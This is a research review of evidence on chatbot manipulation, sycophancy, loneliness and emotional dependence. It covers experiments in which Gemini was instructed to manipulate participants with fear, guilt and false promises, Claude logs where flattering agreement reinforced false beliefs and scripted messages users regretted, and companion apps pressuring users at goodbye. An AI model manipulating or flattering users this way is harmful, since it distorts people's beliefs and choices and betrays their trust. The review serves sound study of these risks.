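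Sabour and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific and through posters on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. About 48% took part in Chinese. Their average age was about 31 and 69% worked full-time, so they were not a typical student sample. They were still well educated, and the researchers excluded anyone with a current physical or mental illness. People with lower self-esteem made more harmful purchases, but self-esteem was one of more than two dozen characteristics in the analysis, so this could easily be a chance result. Social support, the closest measure to isolation, made no clear difference.

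The artificial scenario is a bigger problem than the sample. Participants chose unbranded products for an imaginary person and lost nothing by choosing badly. The top tenth earned a bonus for the quality of their dialogue and for finishing on time, not for their choices. They therefore had little reason to resist a confident adviser. Of those who discussed purchases with the manipulative chatbot, 87% called it helpful and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

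### Small amounts of real money

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report nine studies of the company's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants had something to lose. Each study covered one of three topics: a national policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two dietary supplements. The funds and supplements were fictitious.

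About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked for at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For half of these people, Gemini was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, it was given no tactics and was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Participants could then act on their final view by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up part of a small bonus to make a donation, back their investment plan or try a supplement.

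The next table covers the people who began on the opposite side from the model or the cards. It shows the share who changed sides, calculated from the counts and odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report.

| Topic | One-sided cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

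In policy and finance, the model beat the cards by a wide margin, and telling it to manipulate made little further difference. Across the three topics and four outcomes, the models with and without that instruction differed clearly in only three of 12 comparisons, all of which concerned people's beliefs rather than their actions.

Behaviour also changed less than belief. In finance, 62% of the people who talked to the manipulative version put their bonus into their investment plan, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In the policy studies, donations rose from 12% to 15%, which could be chance, and in health, hardly any more people paid for a supplement. A 30-point gap in beliefs shrank to 10 points or less in behaviour when people could lose a pound, so the gaps Sabour and colleagues measured with ratings would probably also shrink if participants spent their own money.

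King (2026) wrote in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, that the AI was least effective on health. This is true relative to the cards, but the health cards were unusually persuasive. Among people who were undecided or already leaned the model's way, 59% strengthened their view after talking to the manipulative model about health, compared with 49% for finance. With the cards alone, the figures were 58% for health and 17% for finance. The finance effect therefore looks large partly because the finance cards were weak. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also suggest that safety training made the model duller on health. Participants did find it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that topic.

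These studies use "harmful" in an unusual sense. The model argued for the safe fund with some people and for the risky fund with others, but the two funds can't both be the worse choice for the same investor. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harm in itself because it bypasses a person's reasoning, even if the choice turns out well. This is reasonable, but it means their results measure how much a chatbot can shift people's choices. Only Sabour and colleagues measured shifts towards options designed to be worse.

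### More tactics, little more success

Akbulut and colleagues also used a language model to check Gemini's replies in the policy studies for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false promises. At least one appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when its instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal. These rates depend heavily on how borderline replies are labelled. The labelling model was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with people on only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

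More than three times as many replies contained tactics, with roughly the same success. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging a group of people or casting doubt on the user's sources of information was associated with more. No tactic was clearly linked to behaviour. These are correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt mainly when it was already failing to persuade someone. Still, De Freitas and colleagues similarly found that guilt didn't explain why people stayed after saying goodbye.

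One explanation is that chatbots persuade mostly by supplying a lot of information quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems compete with skilled people at changing strangers' views on policy. The AI shifted views by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. In a separate experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. Chatbots may not need tricks to be persuasive, in which case counting tricks is a poor way to identify persuasive chatbots.

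Akbulut and colleagues repeated the policy conversations with a language model playing the participant. Manipulative tactics appeared about twice as often, in 64.5% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3% when it was given only a goal. They attribute the increase to differences between real and simulated users. They were also free to prompt the model more aggressively because no person would read the replies, which may have contributed. A rate measured with simulated users is therefore a poor estimate of what real users encounter, which is a reason for caution about app audits that rely on them. In a third version of the simulation, the closest to an ordinary assistant, the model had no hidden goal and was only asked to help the participant decide. Tactics appeared in 1.9% of its replies.

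### India, the UK and the US

The DeepMind studies are the best direct test here of whether manipulation results depend on WEIRD samples. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in the UK, the US and India on three topics, with four outcomes for each: strengthening a belief, changing sides, agreeing to a further step such as a petition, and giving up money. India differed from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The full results show no clear difference between the UK and the US in 7 of 12 comparisons. The researchers report this as 9 of 14, but three topics and four outcomes make only 12 comparisons. On either count, the British and American participants resembled each other much more than they resembled the Indian participants.

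In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take a further step or give up money. A researcher might therefore have concluded that Indians were harder or easier to influence depending on whether the study measured only beliefs or only actions.

However, these comparisons combine everyone in a country, including the people who only read cards. They show that countries differ in how often people change their minds or part with a bonus, but not whether the model's effect differed between countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of Indian participants would sign a petition after reading cards and 60% after talking to the model, while the British figures are 30% and 40%. The countries would differ, but the model would add ten points in both. A direct test would compare the gap between model and cards across countries,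 and Akbulut and colleagues don't include one in their list of tests.

The tasks also varied by country. Indian participants considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the status of gig workers, while British participants considered private school taxes, high-speed rail and facial recognition. Some of the differences may come from the policies or the size of the bonuses.

The country results don't contradict *Many Labs 2*, which found similar effects in WEIRD and less WEIRD samples, because that project compared effect sizes, while the DeepMind comparisons concern overall rates. Sabour and colleagues found no clear difference between participants who used Chinese and those who used English, but with 233 people they could easily have missed one. It is safest not to assume that a rate measured in Britain also applies in India. Whether manipulation itself works better in one of those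 countries is still unknown.

### What happened in 1.5 million conversations with Claude

In these experiments, the researchers gave the chatbot its aim. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what a deployed assistant does without one, using about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so this is largely a company's study of its own product, with access that outsiders don't have.

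They were looking for what they call disempowerment. A conversation disempowers people if it leaves them with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or with actions that conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for each of these:

- Reality distortion, such as agreeing that the government is plotting against the user.
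- Value judgement distortion, such as ruling on whether the user is a good person.
- Action distortion, such as making the user's decisions or scripting personal messages word for word.

A small Claude model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also summarised the worrying conversations in groups, so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

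Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300 according to Anthropic's summary. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives a rate of 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use.

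Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 of the 1.5 million sampled), users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in some of these they had acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018% (about 270), they seemed to have taken an action that went against their values. One group of users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

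The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so. But labelling mistakes could make them too high, since cases are so rare that false alarms could account for much of the total. Sharma and colleagues checked the ratings and found that more than 95% were within one level of a human's rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who answered "mild" every time would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe".

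Reality distortion in these conversations came most often from Claude's flattering agreement with something the user already believed, and rarely from outright invention. When Claude judged a partner or a parent, the user had nearly always asked it to. The chatbot in the manipulation experiments tried to pull people away from the choice they would otherwise have made, whereas Claude more often pushed people further in the direction they were already going.

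### Experiments on flattery

That makes experiments on sycophantic models, which flatter users or agree with them too readily, a closer match to everyday use. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied how such models affect people's real conflicts with others. In a live chat experiment, people who talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 1.06 points more in the right on the rating scale and 0.51 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies more highly, trusted the model more and were 0.51 points more inclined to use it again. All of these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

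Ratings from real users of Claude show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The share of thumbs up was higher than average for interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and for those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was below average only where users had acted on the advice or accepted a judgement, often with signs of regret.

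The two kinds of evidence make up for each other's weaknesses. People who rate responses with a thumbs up or down are a self-selected group, and their conversations may differ in many ways besides flattery, so the ratings can't show that flattery caused the approval. Cheng and colleagues can show that flattery causes approval, but not for people using a product in their own time. Together, the evidence makes a good case that people like being agreed with, in the laboratory and outside it, even when the agreement may harm them.

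The evidence on relationships is weaker. In some of the Claude conversations, the model called the user's partner "toxic" and told the user to leave, but nobody knows what those users would have done without that advice. Willingness to repair a relationship is also an imperfect measure of benefit, because some relationships ought to end, and neither a rating scale nor one person's account can show which ones.

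If users reward agreement, training on their ratings could teach a model to flatter them without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues tested part of this idea with a preference model, a program used in training to predict which replies people would prefer. They had it score replies to 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. Choosing the highest-scoring replies barely changed the share that were disempowering. This kind of training doesn't seem to create the problem, at least on those prompts, but it doesn't remove it either.

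The problem may have grown over time. Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the overall rise was gradual, and users may also have changed what they discussed or which conversations they rated.

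### Whether the results transfer to companions

Akbulut and colleagues say they didn't test subjects such as companionship, romance and mental health, and King notes that the behaviour they observed doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world. Claude is a general assistant, though some people treat it as a partner or a therapist. In conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm were more common when the user seemed attached to Claude. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority had the strongest links with harm. However, the same model rated attachment and harm from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation might have scored highly on both.

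The riskiest topics also differ between the experiments and the logs. Sabour and colleagues found more harmful shifts for purchases than for emotional dilemmas (49% against 32% across all three chatbots combined), and Gemini also did best against the cards on finance. In the Claude conversations, personal relationships were the main concern. The most likely reason is that people in the experiments considered unfamiliar products, on which they had no firm opinion to defend, and someone else's quarrel. Real users bring their own quarrels and often want the chatbot to take their side. For companions, the ranking from the logs is probably the better guide.

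Whether deployed AI steers users towards harmful choices depends on what "steering" means. Deployed assistants sometimes reinforce false beliefs and make personal decisions for users without any instruction to manipulate them. None of this evidence shows a deployed companion secretly steering people towards a harmful purchase or away from their friends, but the Claude analysis wasn't designed to detect a hidden aim, and it covered only one company's assistant. When users say goodbye, some companion apps do pressure them with emotional replies.

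A company could get much of the effect of manipulation without asking for it. In the DeepMind studies, giving the model a goal was enough to produce most of the change in beliefs, even when the instructions ruled out deception. A companion whose maker tells it to sell subscriptions would be in much the same position as that version of Gemini. This is the most realistic way the experimental results could apply to deployed companions, and an outsider reading the transcripts might find few obvious manipulative tactics.

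The direction of the flattery results holds up fairly well, since users both in the lab and in real use approve of the model that agrees with them. There is no comparable test for hidden aims. A persuasive model would probably still influence real users in the same direction as in the lab, especially given the donations that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. But giving to a well-known charity is very different from acting against one's own interests, and real users can close the app, search for reviews or ask a friend.

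The sizes can't yet be compared, because the experiments and the logs measure different things. The experiments show how much more often people choose badly when a chatbot is trying to make them do so. The number of bad choices in the real world also depends on how often chatbots try:

Extra harmful choices = decisions discussed × share in which the chatbot has a harmful aim × increase in harmful choices when it does

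Nobody has measured what share of purchase discussions involve such an aim. If, for illustration, it were one in 1,000, and the full 33-point increase applied, there would be about 33 extra harmful choices per 100,000 discussions. The increase is also uncertain. It would probably be smaller when people spend their own money, and it could be larger for people who are ill, isolated or attached to the chatbot.

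These experiments are hard to apply to companions mainly because the researchers told the model to mislead participants. Recruiting a representative group of companion users would not have removed this problem.

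## Loneliness after fifteen minutes and after a year

Several laboratory experiments suggest that talking to an AI companion makes people feel less lonely, as many of the apps promise. But researchers who followed people for weeks or months have mostly found no such benefit, and some have found that people grew lonelier.

The main evidence for a benefit comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), a working paper with six studies. In its abstract, they wrote that a companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week". In the journal version (2026), which has five studies, they claim "momentary reductions in loneliness after use". The working paper's figures support this narrower claim better.

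### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues recruited people on Mechanical Turk to spend fifteen minutes in one of five ways. Some talked to Jessie, an earlier version of the chatbot from the farewell experiments. Others talked to the same chatbot but were told it was a person, talked to another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone with no device. Before and after, participants rated their agreement with three statements about loneliness, such as "I feel left out", on a 100-point scale.

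| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

The chatbot clearly beat sitting alone, which made people lonelier. The better-known comparisons, with a human partner and with YouTube, are much less certain. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the chatbot worked as well as a person and better than YouTube, because loneliness fell significantly in the chatbot and human-partner groups but not in the YouTube group. That doesn't establish that the chatbot and YouTube differed. Their test statistics imply that loneliness fell 3.7 points more with the chatbot than with YouTube, with a standard error of about 2.4, so chance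 could explain the gap. The same calculation for the chatbot and the human partner gives a difference close to zero, but with so few people, either could have been better by six points or more.

The human partner was also a stranger paid to type for fifteen minutes, and matching that is a much lower standard than matching a friend. The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited for failing a comprehension check, mostly on a question whose wording may have been confusing. The results held when the researchers included them.

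Two larger experiments from May 2024 are more convincing. In one, 1,381 people each talked to one of three chatbots running on GPT-4: a caring one named Jessie, an assistant that avoided emotional replies, or a limited chatbot that helped only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't clearly change with the limited chatbot. Jessie's advantage over the limited chatbot was half a standard deviation.

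Asking people about their loneliness before the chat might have hinted at what the researchers hoped to find, so they ran another experiment in which 713 people rated their loneliness only afterwards. The average rating was 25.6 with Jessie and 36.9 with the limited chatbot. The second figure is close to what people in the other experiments reported before chatting, so Jessie probably reduced loneliness, rather than the limited chatbot increasing it.

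### Feeling heard

De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the relief to feeling heard, the sense that a listener has understood you and paid attention with empathy and respect. Participants rated statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". Jessie averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12.

In a mediation analysis, feeling heard accounted for about 6.1 points of Jessie's advantage over the assistant and 7.9 points of its advantage over the limited chatbot. Ratings of the chatbot's competence accounted for at most 2.7 points of either advantage. The working paper gives 2.7 for the comparison with the assistant and 1.2 for the comparison with the limited chatbot, but these two figures seem to be swapped, because Jessie led the limited chatbot by 31 points on competence and the assistant by only 13.

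People rated how heard and how lonely they felt in the same few minutes, so someone cheered up by the chat may have rated the chatbot more generously. The experiment shows that instructing a model to be warm reduces momentary loneliness, and feeling heard is a plausible reason.

### The relief seems to fade by the next day

The week-long study appears to offer evidence of a more lasting effect. The 314 people in the chatbot group, whose farewells De Freitas and colleagues later counted, rated their loneliness before and after each daily session with Jessie, while 362 others only rated theirs once a day. Over the week, the chatbot group's loneliness averaged 36.6 before a session and 30.7 after, and it fell in every daily session.

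Loneliness also fell from day to day in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day in the chatbot group and 1.4 in the control group. The chatbot therefore can't have caused this decline, and De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins caring.

The chatbot group apparently didn't start its sessions less lonely than the control group, as it should have if the relief had lasted until the next day. The chatbot group's weekly average before sessions was 36.6, while the control group averaged 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1 on the three days for which the working paper's main text gives figures. The comparison is rough because the days don't match exactly, but the result looks more like a fifteen-minute effect repeated seven times than a week-long one.

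### What users of real apps report

Some users of deployed chatbots talk about being lonely. De Freitas and colleagues used a language model to find expressions of loneliness in 3,201 Cleverbot conversations, then checked the results by hand. About 4.9% of the conversations contained one, and those lasted a median of 23 minutes, compared with 10 for the rest. Loneliness also came up in 19.5% of Replika's app store reviews and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned it gave an average of 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 from the others.

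The reviews are consistent with real relief, but people who like an app enough to praise it aren't typical users. Even an honest five-star review might describe only how someone felt just after a good conversation.

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 people who had used companion chatbots at least weekly for a month or more. How often people used the chatbots did not correlate significantly with loneliness, and session length did not directly predict it once the researchers accounted for other characteristics. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use (use that resembles internet addiction) were better predictors. The full model explained about half of the variation in loneliness.

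Liu and colleagues also sorted the respondents into seven types. Some types seemed to gain social confidence from their companions, while others were at risk of withdrawing further from people. This supports the idea that an average can hide opposite effects. But loneliness and problematic use helped define the types, so the fact that some types are lonelier doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonelier.

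These users weren't especially devoted, either. According to MIT Media Lab's *Supportive? Addictive? Abusive?*, 15% used a companion every day. Curiosity about the technology was the most common reason for first trying one, and only 12% had done so for company. Liu and colleagues recruited them through the same paid research site that De Freitas and colleagues had used, and recruiting there may have missed the people who rely on companions most.

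### A year of surveys

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months, surveying them up to four times, four months apart. Half lived in the UK and the rest in the US, Canada and Australia, according to Hedrih's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (2026). In each survey, 26% to 30% said they had used chatbots socially. Social use included getting advice on life decisions as well as regular conversation or companionship, so many of these people may never have opened a companion app.

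Folk and Dunn tested whether loneliness at one survey predicted chatbot use at the next, and the reverse. They measured loneliness in two ways.

| Measure | Lonelier people later used chatbots more | People who used chatbots more were later lonelier |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No clear effect |

The evidence consistently shows that lonely people turn to chatbots, but the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier depends on one question. Dunn offers a plausible explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* (2026): emotional isolation changes more easily than social connection, which is part of a person's stable self-image.

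The effect could also come from measurement error. A single question measures loneliness imprecisely, so it will miss some of the loneliness that people already had at the earlier survey. If that loneliness led them to use chatbots, their use would predict later loneliness without causing it. A broader, more reliable measure should reduce this problem, and the effect did disappear when the broader measure was used.

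Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they didn't test a prediction fixed in advance. They accounted for major events such as breakups and moves, but an illness or a quarrel could also make someone lonelier and more inclined to talk to a chatbot. Fewer than half of the participants, 979 of 2,149, completed all four surveys.

### Trials that lasted for weeks

Randomised trials avoid the problem that lonely people choose to use chatbots more. None has lasted a year, but several have lasted two to four weeks, long enough to look for effects that persist after a session ends.

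In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no clear overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the result rules out a dramatic change but not a modest one in either direction.

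People with a stronger wish to connect with others tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way said it had affected their relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that this is how companions influence social life. People who take a chatbot seriously may also be more willing to credit it with changes in their lives.

Fréget, Reshef and Senik ran a far larger trial in France, described in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?* (2026). They asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365 and reports that the AI group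 rated their conversations as more pleasant than the control group did.

Because the trial was so large, the harm is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be slight. In their registration of the trial, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), Fréget and colleagues calculated that even 8,000 people would be enough to detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations, which few people would notice in themselves.

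The trial also had no group that reflected on personal matters without an AI. Fréget told Fortune that the conversations may sometimes have prolonged rumination and left people less inclined to go out or call someone. Writing about one's troubles in a diary for thirty days might have done the same. The trial shows that encouraging ordinary adults to confide in AI every day is a poor remedy for loneliness, but it is less clear whether the AI or the confiding caused the harm.

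Taking AI away from people who already use it is a closer test of deployed products. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned users of AI assistants either to stop using them for a while or to join a control group. Those who stopped became less lonely and had more social interaction. They gave up all their AI use, including help with work, so the result can't be attributed to companionship, but the effect was in the same direction as in France.

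### Students with a chatbot, a peer or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li, Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia directly tested the claim that a companion is as good as a person. They assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks (UBC Psychology, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). One group texted an unfamiliar first-year student, another talked to a chatbot named Sam that was designed to be an ideal supportive friend, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

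Only the students who texted another student were less lonely on day 15, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to the chatbot, Sam, reduced loneliness no more than journaling did, but students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. If feeling heard were enough to reduce lasting loneliness, Sam should have reduced it more than they did. Li's explanation is that people also need to be able to support someone else. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025), a review of research on close relationships, similarly argues that chatbots require so little of their users that people miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student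 can become a friend to have lunch with, unlike Sam or a stranger on Mechanical Turk.

Other studies of students have had mixed results. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes college students who used Replika on a structured plan of deep conversations, psychological assessments and sharing their feelings. A control group had mental health events, counselling and extra attention from teachers. The two groups began equally lonely, but the Replika group was less lonely after one, three and five months. This is a serious counterexample to the idea that companions help for an hour and harm over months. The structured plan may explain the result, because most people who download Replika don't follow one.

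*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave survey of Chinese students, linked chatbot support to both less and more loneliness. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety at the next survey, and anxiety predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried to separate changes within each student from lasting differences between students, but their statistical model didn't produce a usable estimate. The link between support and anxiety may exist because anxious students value a chatbot's support more.

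### How a companion can comfort people and leave them lonelier

De Freitas and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt at that moment. Fréget and colleagues used the same three-item scale but asked how often people felt lonely, with answers from "hardly ever" to "often". One conversation can easily change how lonely someone says they feel right now without changing how often they say they feel lonely.

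The two are related roughly like this:

Change in average loneliness = change in usual loneliness − (relief after a session × share of waking time that the relief lasts)

Suppose a daily session lowers loneliness by 5.9 points, the average in the week-long study, and the relief lasts for one of sixteen waking hours. The person's average loneliness would fall by only about 0.4 points. If the habit also raised their usual loneliness by one point, perhaps because the conversations replaced some evenings with friends, they would end up about 0.6 points lonelier on average. The relief would have to last about 2.7 hours a day to offset that one-point increase. Only the 5.9 comes from an experiment, and nobody has measured how long the relief lasts.

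A study that compares people before and after each session would miss this harm, because the user would feel better after every conversation. The user might reasonably conclude that the companion was helping.

Some evidence suggests that AI use displaces human contact. The French participants ate alone more often, and the people who stopped using AI assistants had more social interaction. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed Character.AI users a year apart and linked sustained use to lower well-being, mainly through less time with others.

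Self-selection adds to the apparent contradiction. The French research centre CRÉDOC found that 40% of people who used AI for emotional or relational purposes always or often felt alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. That gap could exist because lonely people are more interested in using AI this way. The same tendency could explain much of why heavy ChatGPT users were lonelier in a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT. It can't explain the result of the French experiment, which randomly chose whom to ask to talk to an AI.

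### Sample, duration or measure

The best explanation for the gap is that some studies measure the change in loneliness over a single conversation and others measure it over weeks or longer. In the week-long study, the same people using the same chatbot became less lonely during each session, but their loneliness seemed to have returned by the next. The Canadian students and the French adults also had pleasant or comforting conversations without becoming less lonely over the following weeks.

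Duration probably matters too, since displacement takes time. The trials found no clear effect at two or three weeks and a harmful one at four, but this is weak evidence of a trend because the French trial was many times larger than the other two and could detect effects they would have missed. The Replika study, which lasted longest, found a benefit. A better test would measure the same people before and after sessions and every month for a year, with some randomly assigned to go without a companion.

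Differences between samples explain the least. De Freitas and colleagues, Folk and Dunn, and Fréget and colleagues all studied adults in rich Western countries, most of whom hadn't sought out a companion. Studies on both sides also included students.

The samples limit who the conclusion covers. If companions cause harm by replacing human company, they should do less harm to people who have little company to replace. Dunn raises this possibility for isolated older adults, and Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older people used a chatbot and reported less loneliness. Without a randomised comparison, the pilot can't show that the chatbot caused the change, but it is a reason to run a randomised trial with older people.

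Talking to an AI companion probably reduces real users' loneliness in the moment, as it did in the laboratory. Users' reviews support this, as does how pleasant the French participants found their conversations. The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody has measured users' loneliness just before and just after they talk to a commercial companion. The best available guess for a caring chatbot is the laboratory figure of 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. An ordinary assistant would probably reduce loneliness much less.

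The benefit doesn't extend to lasting loneliness in most adults. The best evidence suggests either no effect or an increase. Any increase is probably small, since the smaller trials would likely have detected a large one. The five-month Replika result is the main source of uncertainty about the direction of the effect.

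## Emotional dependence among heavy users

An average effect on loneliness can be close to zero even if a few users come to rely on a companion so much that they are distressed without it or neglect other people. This emotional dependence is hard to study in an experiment because few participants are likely to develop it. To deal with this problem, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab planned two studies together and published them in 2025. One was a trial that controlled how people used ChatGPT, and the other examined how OpenAI's customers were already using it. In both, the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence, but neither study can establish that heavy use caused it.

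### The trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, report results for 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a formal and distant voice, or an engaging voice that they had instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". They also randomised the topic. Some people received a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some received a practical one, such as learning to budget, and the rest chose their own topics. Everyone could use the account for longer than five minutes a day, and everyone who finished earned $100.

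The trial had four main outcomes.

| Outcome | What the questions cover | Scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling isolated from others | 1 to 4 | Before the trial |
| Socialising | Contact with family and friends | 0 to 5 | Before the trial |
| Emotional dependence | Intense longing, loss of autonomy, self-deception | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |
| Problematic use | Preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 |

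The study first measured dependence late, which is a weakness because any dependence that formed in the first few days became part of the starting point. Another weakness is that the dependence scale comes from research on couples, so someone could be too attached to ChatGPT and still score near the bottom.

Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the version or the topic on any of the four outcomes. But in every condition, people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) also summarise the trial in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, where they divide participants into ten groups by total time. Most people used ChatGPT for about the required 140 minutes, but a few used it for far longer. By the end, the heaviest users were socialising less and had become more dependent. The correlation between time spent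 and change in socialising was −0.22, so time accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that outcome.

Phang and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the same trial, which found less loneliness and dependence with voice than with text among people who had used ChatGPT for the same length of time. This comparison is unreliable because the version people were given could have affected how long they used it. If voice was so engaging that even contented people chatted for an hour, but only lonely people typed for an hour, then the hour-long voice users would be less lonely than the hour-long text users even if voice had no effect on loneliness. Fang and colleagues' current abstract reports no such benefit.

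Participants as a whole were less lonely at the end of the study than at the beginning, but they also socialised less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every group used it. Phang and colleagues list the lack of a control group without ChatGPT among the things they would change.

Of the 2,539 people recruited for the trial, only 981 (39%) counted as finishing. To finish, participants had to complete the surveys, miss no more than three daily surveys in a row and have at least ten conversations with their assigned version of the chatbot. These rules excluded people who tried the chatbot and didn't take to it, who are presumably among the least likely to become dependent.

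### How OpenAI looked for emotional use in real conversations

For the platform study, Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications on just over 3 million conversations, an average of about 12 per conversation. The figure of nearly 40 million conversations that appears in some accounts seems to be a count of the classifications.

The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, which are questions about a conversation for a language model to answer with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Five are about whether the conversation as a whole suggests loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence on the model. The other 20 are about more specific signs. Twelve of these concern the user, for example whether someone prefers the chatbot to people or is upset when it is unavailable. Six concern ChatGPT's replies, such as whether it calls the user "honey", and two concern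 an exchange between them, such as agreeing to be a girlfriend or boyfriend.

The model runs a specific question only if a related broad one returned "yes". Otherwise the specific question counts as "no". This saves a lot of computing on unrelated conversations, but a true case missed at either stage is missed overall. If each stage caught 80% of the true cases that reached it, the two together would catch about 64%.

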